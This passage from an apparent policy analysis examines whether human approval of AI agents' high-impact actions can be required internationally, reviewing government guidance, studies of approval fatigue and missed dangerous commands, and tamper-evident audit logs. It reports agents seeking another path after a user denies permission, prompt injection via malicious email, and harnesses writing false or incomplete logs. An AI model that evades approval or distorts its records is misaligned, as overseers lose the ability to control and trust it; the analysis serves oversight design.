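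Hong Kong's privacy commissioner followed on 25 August with guidance on personal data. Reed Smith's *Hong Kong’s new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy* describes it as the office's first publication devoted to AI agents. The guidance would barely concern a payment between companies, but an agent that emails a patient list to the wrong clinic would be a central case.

The clearest call for approval is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, as Reed Smith notes. The American NSA (2026) announced its part on 30 April. Under the heading "Human in the loop", the agencies advise operators to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions "without prior human approval".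 They list system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress" (data leaving the organisation's network) as examples of actions where a mistake has serious consequences.

The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary, a point the other texts mostly leave open. An agent that decides for itself whether a payment is serious enough to show the manager could easily judge wrongly or be manipulated by a malicious email. Requests to delete logs should also require human approval, because otherwise an agent could act without approval and then remove the evidence.

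Other parts of the guidance are less suited to an international rule. Each operator is supposed to classify its agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so two factories could classify the same 250,000-euro payment differently and both follow the guidance. "Network egress" is a poor category for an inspector, because almost every email and web search sends some data out. Approval also doesn't always involve a person. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and add a human only when the stakes are high, so a government could truthfully report that all its moderate-stakes actions had approval even if no person had looked at any of them.

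The agencies conclude that human oversight, monitoring and accountability are "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". In a disclaimer a few pages later, they state that the material is general and not legal advice. These statements are compatible because the agencies, as security experts, think approval is necessary but have no power to make companies adopt it.

In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued further advice of its own, urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, this guidance is interim and has an organisation first decide whether its agent should only make suggestions, act with a human approving each step, or act alone. The more freely the agent can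 act, the stronger the controls must be. The April text instead calls for prior approval of every high-impact action.

The terms may also have changed meaning between the two. In Heaton's summary, the three British terms place the human in, on or out of the loop. If they follow the order of the three choices, an agent that needs approval for every step has a human *on* the loop. The April guidance puts approval under human *in* the loop. Heaton is a consultant summarising for small businesses, so the mismatch could come from his summary. But an international text that relied on these phrases would invite confusion. The wording "a named person approved this action before it ran" would be clearer and barely longer.

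### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires a company's AI agent to get human approval before acting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026. The initiative includes a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and keep records that link actions to agents. An approval rule would need all three, but NIST's standards are generally voluntary for companies.

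Federal agencies face stricter rules for their own AI. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires human oversight of "high-impact" systems, roughly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. This is again a duty of oversight, and agencies have some discretion in how they meet it.

The best example of a binding rule that reserves a decision to humans is California's Senate Bill 1120, a health insurance law that took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity, a determination that only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make. The law is a good model because it names the action and the kind of person who must decide, leaves insurers free to use software to speed up favourable decisions, and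 opens the software to inspection by the state regulator. Its weakness, shared by every rule of this type, is that a doctor who rapidly signs refusals on a computer's recommendation might satisfy the wording.

By contrast, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Its drafters were thinking of simple ordering programs, but the wording fits an AI purchasing agent well. If country A were Ohio, the manufacturer would probably have to honour the valve order even though no manager had seen it.

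A state could still require approval. It could fine the manufacturer for bypassing its manager and also hold it to the contract. That is probably the fairest arrangement, since the supplier in country B can't know what went on in the manufacturer's offices. But a treaty that automatically voided unapproved transactions would conflict with the law of nearly every American state.

### Shared wording and shared obligation

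The rules differ on nearly every point an inspector would need to check. The table lists six of the rules, including the payment rule, which covers agents only because it covers payments generally.

| Rule or text | Covered actions | Who approves | When | What the record contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Implementation Opinions | Three classes of decision, with no actions listed | The user | Not fixed, possibly far in advance | Traceability in key settings, contents open | Policy document without penalties |
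| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Two competent people | Before anyone acts on the match | Time of use, database, matched input, verifiers | Binding, but not before 2 December 2027 |
| EU strong customer authentication | Most electronic payments | The payer | Before the payment, with exemptions | Evidence of authentication, which the bank needs in a dispute | Binding now |
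| Singapore, IMDA framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | A person the deployer chooses | Before the action | Logs that the deployer designs | Voluntary |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | High-impact actions, such as deleting critical records | A person the operator chooses | Before the action | Comprehensive logs, including use of tools | Voluntary |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | A physician or other qualified professional | The person makes the decision | Software open to the state regulator | Binding now |

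The second column largely reflects the job of whoever wrote the text. Cybersecurity agencies focus on deleted records and data leaving the network, payment regulators on fraud, and privacy commissioners on personal data, while a health insurance law deals with care. Each list is sensible for its field, but the differences are a problem for a common rule, because governments would have to agree on a list that no single regulator in any country is responsible for.

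Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent pay new suppliers without showing anyone the payments. In Singapore it would be ignoring official advice, and in the five countries it would be ignoring advice that their security agencies call essential. In China, it could argue that a general permission counted as authorisation. In the EU it might have to authenticate the payment, unless its corporate payment system is exempt. None of the AI-specific texts described here would clearly make the payment unlawful. The company might still be liable under other law, for example if it had neglected its duties to shareholders, but that law applies whether a human or an agent was careless.

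The EU, China and South Korea have similar binding rules on a related subject, automated decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When an exception for contracts or consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their interests, and to refuse such decisions if software alone made them. South Korea's data protection law gives people similar rights to refuse or to ask for an explanation.

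Three quite different legal systems have accepted that decisions about a person's loan or job shouldn't always be left entirely to a machine. This is better evidence that a shared norm is possible than any of the guidance on agents, because companies can face legal consequences for ignoring it. But these laws still fall short of an approval requirement. Under the Chinese and Korean laws, the person affected has to object, often after learning of the decision, so a company could automatically refuse ten thousand applications and give a human review only to the forty people who complained. The rights also don't help with a wiped database or a payment to a fraudster, because no individual is the subject of the decision.

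South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, it states this requirement in general terms and doesn't require human approval for each action.

Of the guidance texts, only the five-country one is the joint work of several governments. Those governments are close intelligence allies who share a language and much of their legal tradition, so their agreement is little evidence of what China and the United States could accept. The Chinese and five-country texts do overlap on paper, since both keep some actions away from the agent's sole discretion and both call for traceable behaviour. Negotiators could quickly draft the opening sentence of a joint statement from this material, but nothing in the existing texts sets out what each side must do and for which actions.

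### International law and the UN's cyber norms

One treaty, the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts, deals directly with transactions that nobody reviewed. Under Article 12, a contract formed by automated systems doesn't lose its validity merely because no natural person reviewed each step. The reasoning is the same as in the American model law, so here too an international approval norm would do better to put a duty on the deployer than to invalidate the contract.

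The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, whose signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States, is broader and vaguer. Article 8 commits parties to adopt adequate transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk. A state could comply by requiring human approval, or by requiring monitoring and a stop button instead.

A more ambitious argument starts from a general duty that states owe one another. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It set out the principle that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the resulting standard due diligence. It requires a state to make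 reasonable efforts to prevent such acts, but doesn't make it liable for every harm that starts on its territory.

Partnership on AI applies this reasoning to agents. Suppose a company in country A runs an agent that begins to break into hospital networks in country B. Under the due diligence argument, A is responsible if the harm is serious enough to violate B's rights, A knew or should have known about it, and A failed to take reasonable steps within its power. If experts everywhere came to regard human approval as basic care for agents with access to foreign networks, a state that let companies run such agents without it might be failing to take reasonable steps. Voluntary guidance such as the five-country text would matter because it helps to establish what reasonable care is.

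This argument has several weak points. The most serious is probably the knowledge requirement, since governments rarely know what a private company's agents are doing, and lawyers disagree about how far "should have known" extends. Due diligence also leaves the choice of means to the state. State A could answer that it takes reasonable care without requiring approval, because it licenses operators, makes them pay for damage and can disconnect their servers. The harm must also be serious enough. An attack on a hospital might qualify, but an ordinary payment to the wrong supplier would fall far short.

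States disagree on whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does, but Britain stated in 2021 that state practice was not yet sufficient to establish a specific rule of this kind for cyber activities. Britain is also one of the five countries whose agencies recommend human approval, so a government that favours the safeguard at home will not necessarily accept a legal duty to impose it.

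The UN's cyber norms avoid this dispute because they are voluntary. A group of government experts agreed on eleven norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. Another is that they should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Read literally, the first norm may not cover a private company's agent that runs out of control on its own, because an "internationally wrongful act" is a breach by a state.

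In 2021 a second group of experts explained that, under the norm on territory, a state that learns of such an act, or receives a notification in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. The state is not expected to monitor all online activity within its borders. If B told A about the attacks on B's hospitals, A would therefore have to look into them and, if it could, stop them. To do that, A would need to find the operator and shut the agent down quickly, so a register of agents and a reliable stop button would be more useful than an approval gate. A could follow the norm in full without ever requiring a person to approve the agent's actions.

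## What a human approval shows about human judgement

The second premise, that approval secures real human judgement, is a claim about how people behave. The purchasing manager who approves the valve payment at 10:02 may have phoned the supplier first, or she may just want to clear her screen before a meeting. Most of the evidence on routine requests counts against the premise, and there is much less evidence on rare, large ones.

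Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's proposals, which leads people to accept them even when they are wrong. It can affect a manager who reviews only one payment a month, because the agent has been right for two years. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Even a manager who distrusts the agent may stop reading by the two-hundredth request of the day.

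People who approve an agent's work can also lose the skill to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the work she must take over when it fails. A purchasing manager who no longer chooses suppliers herself will gradually forget how to spot a suspicious one.

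### How often people approve

Most of the data comes from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic, the American company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in a March 2026 engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users accept 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

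A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 97. But many users evidently didn't want to be asked at all. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

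Automatic approval also grows with experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of the agent's work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That strategy is sensible for code that a programmer can restore, but not for a payment that has already left the bank. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, suggests a less favourable explanation, that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

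The same users object much more often to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Some of those rejections presumably mean only that the user wants another feature, so they don't measure vigilance. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan than with a line of code. A rule could therefore require approval at the planning stage, but approving a plan to restock valves would be close to a standing authorisation.

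Users also cannot judge some requests from the information they are given. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request included too little detail. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

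### Tests with planted errors

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The company's automatic checker, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

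Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose employer's database was at stake would probably take more care. Low stakes don't explain the drop from 17 to 5 percent so easily, since the stakes were the same throughout. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic checker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

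Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the checker by default instead of asking the user. A law requiring human approval for every command would forbid that default and require a check that did far worse in Anthropic's test. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary, and seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. They were apparently reading the requests, since the approval rate ranged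 from 88 percent for an unrequested call to the airport to 21 percent for a public post about the trip. Some of what Yan counts as overreach may have seemed helpful to them, especially as no real money was involved.

Another group in the experiment first wrote general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions that came back to them as requests. They were no stricter than the people who decided on everything, although they answered an average of 10.9 requests rather than 18. Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that shortening the list of covered actions may not be enough to restore attention.

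People's confidence in a result doesn't reliably show whether they checked it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes made errors the standard checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the errors in their tasks and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, but both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

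A visible failure helped participants catch a later hidden error, but perhaps only briefly. They caught the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

A better display may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives its user. The twelve participants in their final study found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. In an earlier round, one participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained only two.

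Legislators faced this problem before AI agents existed. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people were generally unable to provide the oversight required, and that requiring it made faulty systems look safer than they were. Gaube and colleagues cite his work when they warn of an "illusion of control".

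At a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's permission. The workers had other information about the families to compare with the scores. The most useful lesson for an approval rule may be that approvers need such information too. A purchasing manager who knows the valve trade has some chance of noticing a strange supplier, but a clerk who sees only the agent's summary has very little.

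### Reviewer workload

Careful review also takes time that somebody has to pay for. If *N* agents each request *a* approvals a day and each approval takes *t* minutes, the deployer needs *N* × *a* × *t* / 480 reviewer shifts a day, at 480 minutes per eight-hour shift. A company with 1,000 agents, 20 gated actions per agent per day and two minutes per action would need 40,000 minutes of review, or about 83 shifts, every day. Each reviewer would decide 240 requests without a break and would reach the fiftieth after an hour and forty minutes. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after that point.

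Two minutes may be too short as well, so the table also uses 10.8 minutes, the average for participants who caught the hidden error in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. That time included getting the code written and repaired, so someone reviewing payments might need less.

| Actions that need approval | Requests a day | Shifts at 2 minutes | Shifts at 10.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
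| 20 per agent a day | 20,000 | 83.3 | 450 |
| 84 percent fewer | 3,200 | 13.3 | 72 |
| One per agent a day | 1,000 | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| One per agent every 20 working days | 50 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The 84 percent cut in permission requests comes from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reports that Anthropic achieved it by confining its coding agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. The same reduction may not be possible for purchasing agents. The last row is closer to what two countries might agree on, which is a short list of large payments and mass deletions. One reviewer could almost handle those approvals even at the slower pace, and the company could afford to give the job to someone senior.

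A company could instead let software choose which requests a person sees. The March version of Anthropic's checker stopped only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If nearly all of the 20,000 requests were harmless, a reviewer would get about 80 a day, less than three hours' work. But the checker also let through 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and no person would have seen those. This kind of escalation trigger may be good security, but it wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a person to approve every payment above a threshold.

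A broad approval requirement can be less safe than a narrow one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and shows, in a model with simulated reviewers, that sending reviewers more actions to check can produce worse results. An attacker could exploit this. For example, if a company has 20,000 requests a day, a fraudster would only need to hide one false invoice among them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries.

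### What a rule could require beyond a click

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists several things an overseer needs, including the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, and self-control. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly discusses whether people can understand a system, decide in time and act in a way that affects its use. An approval rule could require deployers to meet such conditions. An inspector can easily check some of them, but most of those are also easy to fake.

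**Competence.** Some laws already require overseers to be competent, and the results for advanced programmers suggest that this matters. Approvers need to know the work, so it is more important for the approver of the valve payment to understand purchasing than AI. An inspector can read diplomas and training records, but a company could meet the requirement with a one-hour online course or let a junior employee use the qualified manager's login.

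The log could record how long each request was open, and a law could set a minimum. But an approver could open a request, do something else and click when the minimum has passed. Spending longer on a review also may not make it better, since people might take longer because they have already noticed something odd. A limit on the number of approvals per person per day is probably more useful. An inspector could check it by dividing the day's approvals by the number of approvers. To cheat, a company would have to invent staff or share accounts.

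An inspector can see whether the approval screen shows the payee, the account number and the source of each. A company could pass that inspection and still bury the important fact under forty pages of detail, or have the agent write a reassuring summary. Anthropic uses a language model as a checker and removes the agent's explanations from what it reads, so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. Anthropic found that the checker did worse when it read both the explanations and the tools' output. People may not respond exactly as a language model does, but the precaution seems sensible for them too. The screen could take the account number directly from the payment order and show whether the company has paid that account before.

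**Authority to refuse.** An approver who loses her bonus when orders are late has little real authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not benefit from the approval and that employers drop targets that reward volume. An inspector can read bonus schemes and check who reports to whom, but these won't show pressure a manager applies in conversation. A refusal must also end the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a user denies permission, so the rule should treat a slightly altered request for the same purpose as a new covered action.

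**Planted test cases.** The deployer inserts known errors among the real requests and counts how many the approver catches, much as airports add fake weapon images to X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. This is the only one of the six measures that directly tests whether people notice bad requests. A company that writes its own tests can game the measure by making them very easy or warning its staff. The figure would be much more reliable if an inspector wrote the tests and inserted them without notice.

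She would also need months of testing to get even a rough estimate of how many planted requests an approver catches. Suppose an approver gets 50 requests a day and one of them is a test. After 100 working days, or about five months, an approver whose true catch rate is 85 percent could easily score anywhere from 78 to 92 percent. She would also need access to the live approval system and a safe way to ensure that no planted payment runs. A government might give its own regulator this access, but it would hardly give it to a rival, which could then insert false payment orders into its factories' approval systems.

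Reported refusal rates are the easiest figures to collect but the hardest to interpret. If one request in a thousand is fraudulent, an excellent approver refuses 20 out of 20,000 and a very poor one refuses none, so their approval rates are 99.9 and 100 percent. A company could also meet a legal minimum refusal rate of 2 percent by having its agent submit a few hundred obviously bad requests for staff to turn down. Changes within one person's record are more informative. An approver who refuses fewer requests late in the afternoon, or spends less time on each request as the requests become more complicated, is probably tired.

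Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the figures to judge staff. Once staff know what is being measured, they will also work to improve the figures instead of the reviews.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the resulting choice for regulators between checklists and experiments with real overseers. A checklist is cheap, but a company can meet every item on it even if its overseers fail to catch problems. An experiment gives actual evidence of how well oversight works, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. They also point out that there is no agreed standard for how good oversight must be to count as effective.

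Current practice leans towards the checklist. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translated the Act's requirements into concrete checks. All seven of their checks under human agency and oversight concern procedures and features, such as whether an operator can take control, and none measures whether operators notice errors. Checklists would also be the easiest for two countries to exchange, so an international rule would probably come to rely on them unless it explicitly required planted tests.

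### The value of approval when judgement is weak

Defenders of approval requirements can reply that a click is useful even if the person clicking isn't thinking hard, because it slows the agent down, identifies someone responsible, and leaves a record.

Requiring human approval helps by delaying an agent's actions. If each payment waits for a person, an agent hijacked by a malicious email can't empty an account in four seconds, and the bank or a colleague may notice the problem in the meantime. However, a compulsory one-hour delay would achieve this without any approver, and more reliably than a tired approver who clicks within seconds.

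Naming the manager who approves a payment gives her a reason to look at it and lets investigators know whom to ask. But Gaube and colleagues cite work by M. C. Elish on how people with little control over an automated system can become scapegoats for its failures. Elish called them "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An approver with 240 requests a day would fit this description, because the manufacturer could blame her for a fraud that its own staffing had made almost inevitable. An approval law should therefore keep the company liable, and hold the approver personally responsible only if she had the time and information to do better.

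The record is the strongest part of the reply because it depends least on the approver's state of mind. If 250,000 euros go to a fraudster, investigators can check what was on her screen, including whether it showed that the account number came from an email. They can then correct the screen, even if she never read it.

None of this helps if human approval replaces better safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Relying on human approval alone would have let 910 run. A law should therefore require human approval in addition to automatic checks and never accept it as a replacement for them.

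The accountability reply shows that an approval requirement isn't pointless, but it doesn't establish the second premise as stated. That premise is probably false for a reviewer who handles hundreds of requests a day. It is plausible for one who reviews a few large actions a week, knows the business and has time to make a phone call, though none of these experiments tested a finance manager reviewing a 250,000-euro payment. A rule could support the more modest claim that a named person had the exact proposal in front of her and could have refused it. An inspector from country B might confirm that much, and planted tests could measure how often such people catch an obvious fraud, but neither would show whether this manager thought about this payment at 10:02.

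## What an audit log can prove about approvals

An inspector needs an audit log, a time-stamped record of what an agent did and who approved it, to confirm that the purchasing manager saw the exact valve payment. The third premise, that compliance leaves evidence, depends on this log. A well-designed log can come close to showing that a person approved the valve payment before the money left. Showing that no other covered payment bypassed approval is much harder, because a log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it.

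### The fields of an approval record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that saves eight kinds of information about each action, from what the model proposed to what changed as a result. For human approval, it saves the approver's identity, the prompt she saw and the time. The table adapts this to the valve payment, with invented details.

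| Field | Entry for the valve payment | Who outside the company could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent, version 4.2 | Possibly the provider |
| Exact action | Pay 250,000 euros to the new supplier's account ending 4417, for invoice 386 | The bank |
| Approver | The purchasing manager, signed in with her own security key | Nobody, unless an outside service handles sign-in |
| Time | Request at 9:54, approval at 10:02, expiry at 10:17 | Nobody, unless an outside service stamps the approval |
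| Information shown | Payee, amount, account number, a note that the number came from an email, and a warning that the company has never paid this account | Nobody |
| Decision | Approved once, without changes | Nobody, unless an outside service handles approvals |
| Outcome | The bank sent the payment at 10:03 | The bank and the supplier |

The exact action is the most important field, since a record that reads only "payment approved" would fit a payment to anybody. At least one current draft standard has this weakness. The IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a text on identity management for AI agents, known as AIMS. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient.

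The log should also include refused and expired requests. Otherwise nobody could score planted tests, or notice that the agent had submitted the same payment five times until someone approved it. The timing of the entries matters too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guidance calls for software to create each record when the event happens, rather than only reconstructing it after the whole task is finished.

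Designers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to log it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, includes it in session logs. An approval rule can probably do without it, because the inspector needs to know what the manager saw and what the bank paid. Logging the agent's reasons for preferring the supplier would mostly put more secrets at risk.

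### How signatures and hash chains protect the record

The approval gate compares two digests before it lets a payment run. For somebody to trust the record months later, the manager also has to sign the digest. She signs it digitally with a private key kept on her phone or a security token, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

In the valve case, the software writes the payment in a fixed format and computes its digest. The manager's device shows her the payment and, if she approves, signs the digest together with her decision, the time and a single-use number. An inspector who arrives in December recomputes the digest from the payment in the log and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed even one digit of the account number or moved her signature to another payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature or token of this kind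 instead of a line of text that only names the approver.

The format must be fixed because "250,000.00" and "250000" have different digests although they are the same amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore use an encoding with strict rules for writing numbers and ordering fields.

The digest alone does not show what was on the manager's screen. Faulty or malicious software could display a payment to the old supplier while her phone signs the digest of a payment to the new one. So the signed material should include the text she saw, and the device that holds her key should itself display the payee and amount.

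Signatures protect single records, but someone could still remove a whole record. A tamper-evident log makes later changes and deletions detectable, usually with a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, has a typical version. Each row contains a sequence number, the hash of the row before it and a hash of its own:

h(n) = H( h(n−1), n, e(n) )

Here *n* is the row's number, *e(n)* its content, and *H* a hash function, which produces a digest. Suppose the valve approval is row 812 and somebody changes the amount to 25,000 euros. The row's content no longer matches its hash. If that person computes a new hash for row 812, row 813 still contains the old one, so they also have to recompute row 813 and every later row. Deleting row 812 also breaks the chain and leaves a gap in the row numbers.

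An outsider will often want to check one entry without seeing the rest. Designers allow this by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. The outsider needs only the hashes along the path from the entry to the top. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), such a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, or fourteen hashes.

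If the company keeps the only copy of the log, it can change row 812 and recompute every later row in moments, and the new chain will be consistent. Zhang doesn't defend against a person with full control of the machine, and under an approval rule that person works for the company being inspected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that an operator who keeps its own tamper-evident log still has to be trusted.

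The usual remedy is to give the latest hash at regular intervals to an outsider, such as an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public blockchain. The company then can't rewrite earlier entries without contradicting the hash it handed over. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust, and put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events. Two countries negotiating an approval rule could name a time-stamping service in the agreement, which would remove most of the blockchain's advantage.

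The interval between these handovers matters more for approvals than for most records. Suppose the agent pays the supplier at 10:03 a.m. with no approval, the company notices at 3:00 p.m., and the manager agrees to sign an approval dated 10:02 a.m. If the company hands over its latest hash only at midnight, it can rebuild the day's chain with the false approval before the payment, and every later check will succeed.

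Apart from this window, the technology works well and adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests and added about 48 microseconds per event. But they state that they do not aim for completeness, which would mean that every action the rule covers appears in the log.

### What an intact log can leave out

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain makes an agent's record true. The software that runs an agent's tools, which the paper calls the harness, normally also writes the agent's log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, the coding tool aider, and made the harness write falsehoods as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, as it should have, because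 nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

Logs can also have gaps when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single request, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model left out tool requests that the model had made, though each record looked complete.

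Careful reading is a poor way to find altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and had three people read each version. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the unaltered ones. One language model did somewhat better, flagging 49 percent and 5 percent. The researchers chose alterations that a strong model couldn't pick out when it compared the two versions side by side, so cruder forgeries may be easier to notice, but a company hiding an unapproved payment would presumably also try to make its changes hard to detect.

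Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The judgements came from a language model's analysis of the source code, and analysis with another company's model gave the same result. Surapani and colleagues concluded from their review that few documented deployments reliably make each consequential action traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

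The experiments in *Hearsay* covered model replies and tool results, and the researchers had answered the end-user products' confirmation requests in advance, so they provide only indirect evidence about approval records. But approval records have the same weakness. If the agent's software writes "approved by the purchasing manager" into the log, the inspector has no evidence of the approval except what the software wrote. A signature is better evidence only if the software cannot use the manager's key. Some companies may find it convenient to keep approvers' keys on the server that runs the agent, where the software could sign for all of them.

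A valid signature shows only that somebody used the approver's key. Even if the key is on her phone, a colleague who knew her code could have used it. The signature also doesn't show that anyone thought about the payment.

### Which claims the records can settle

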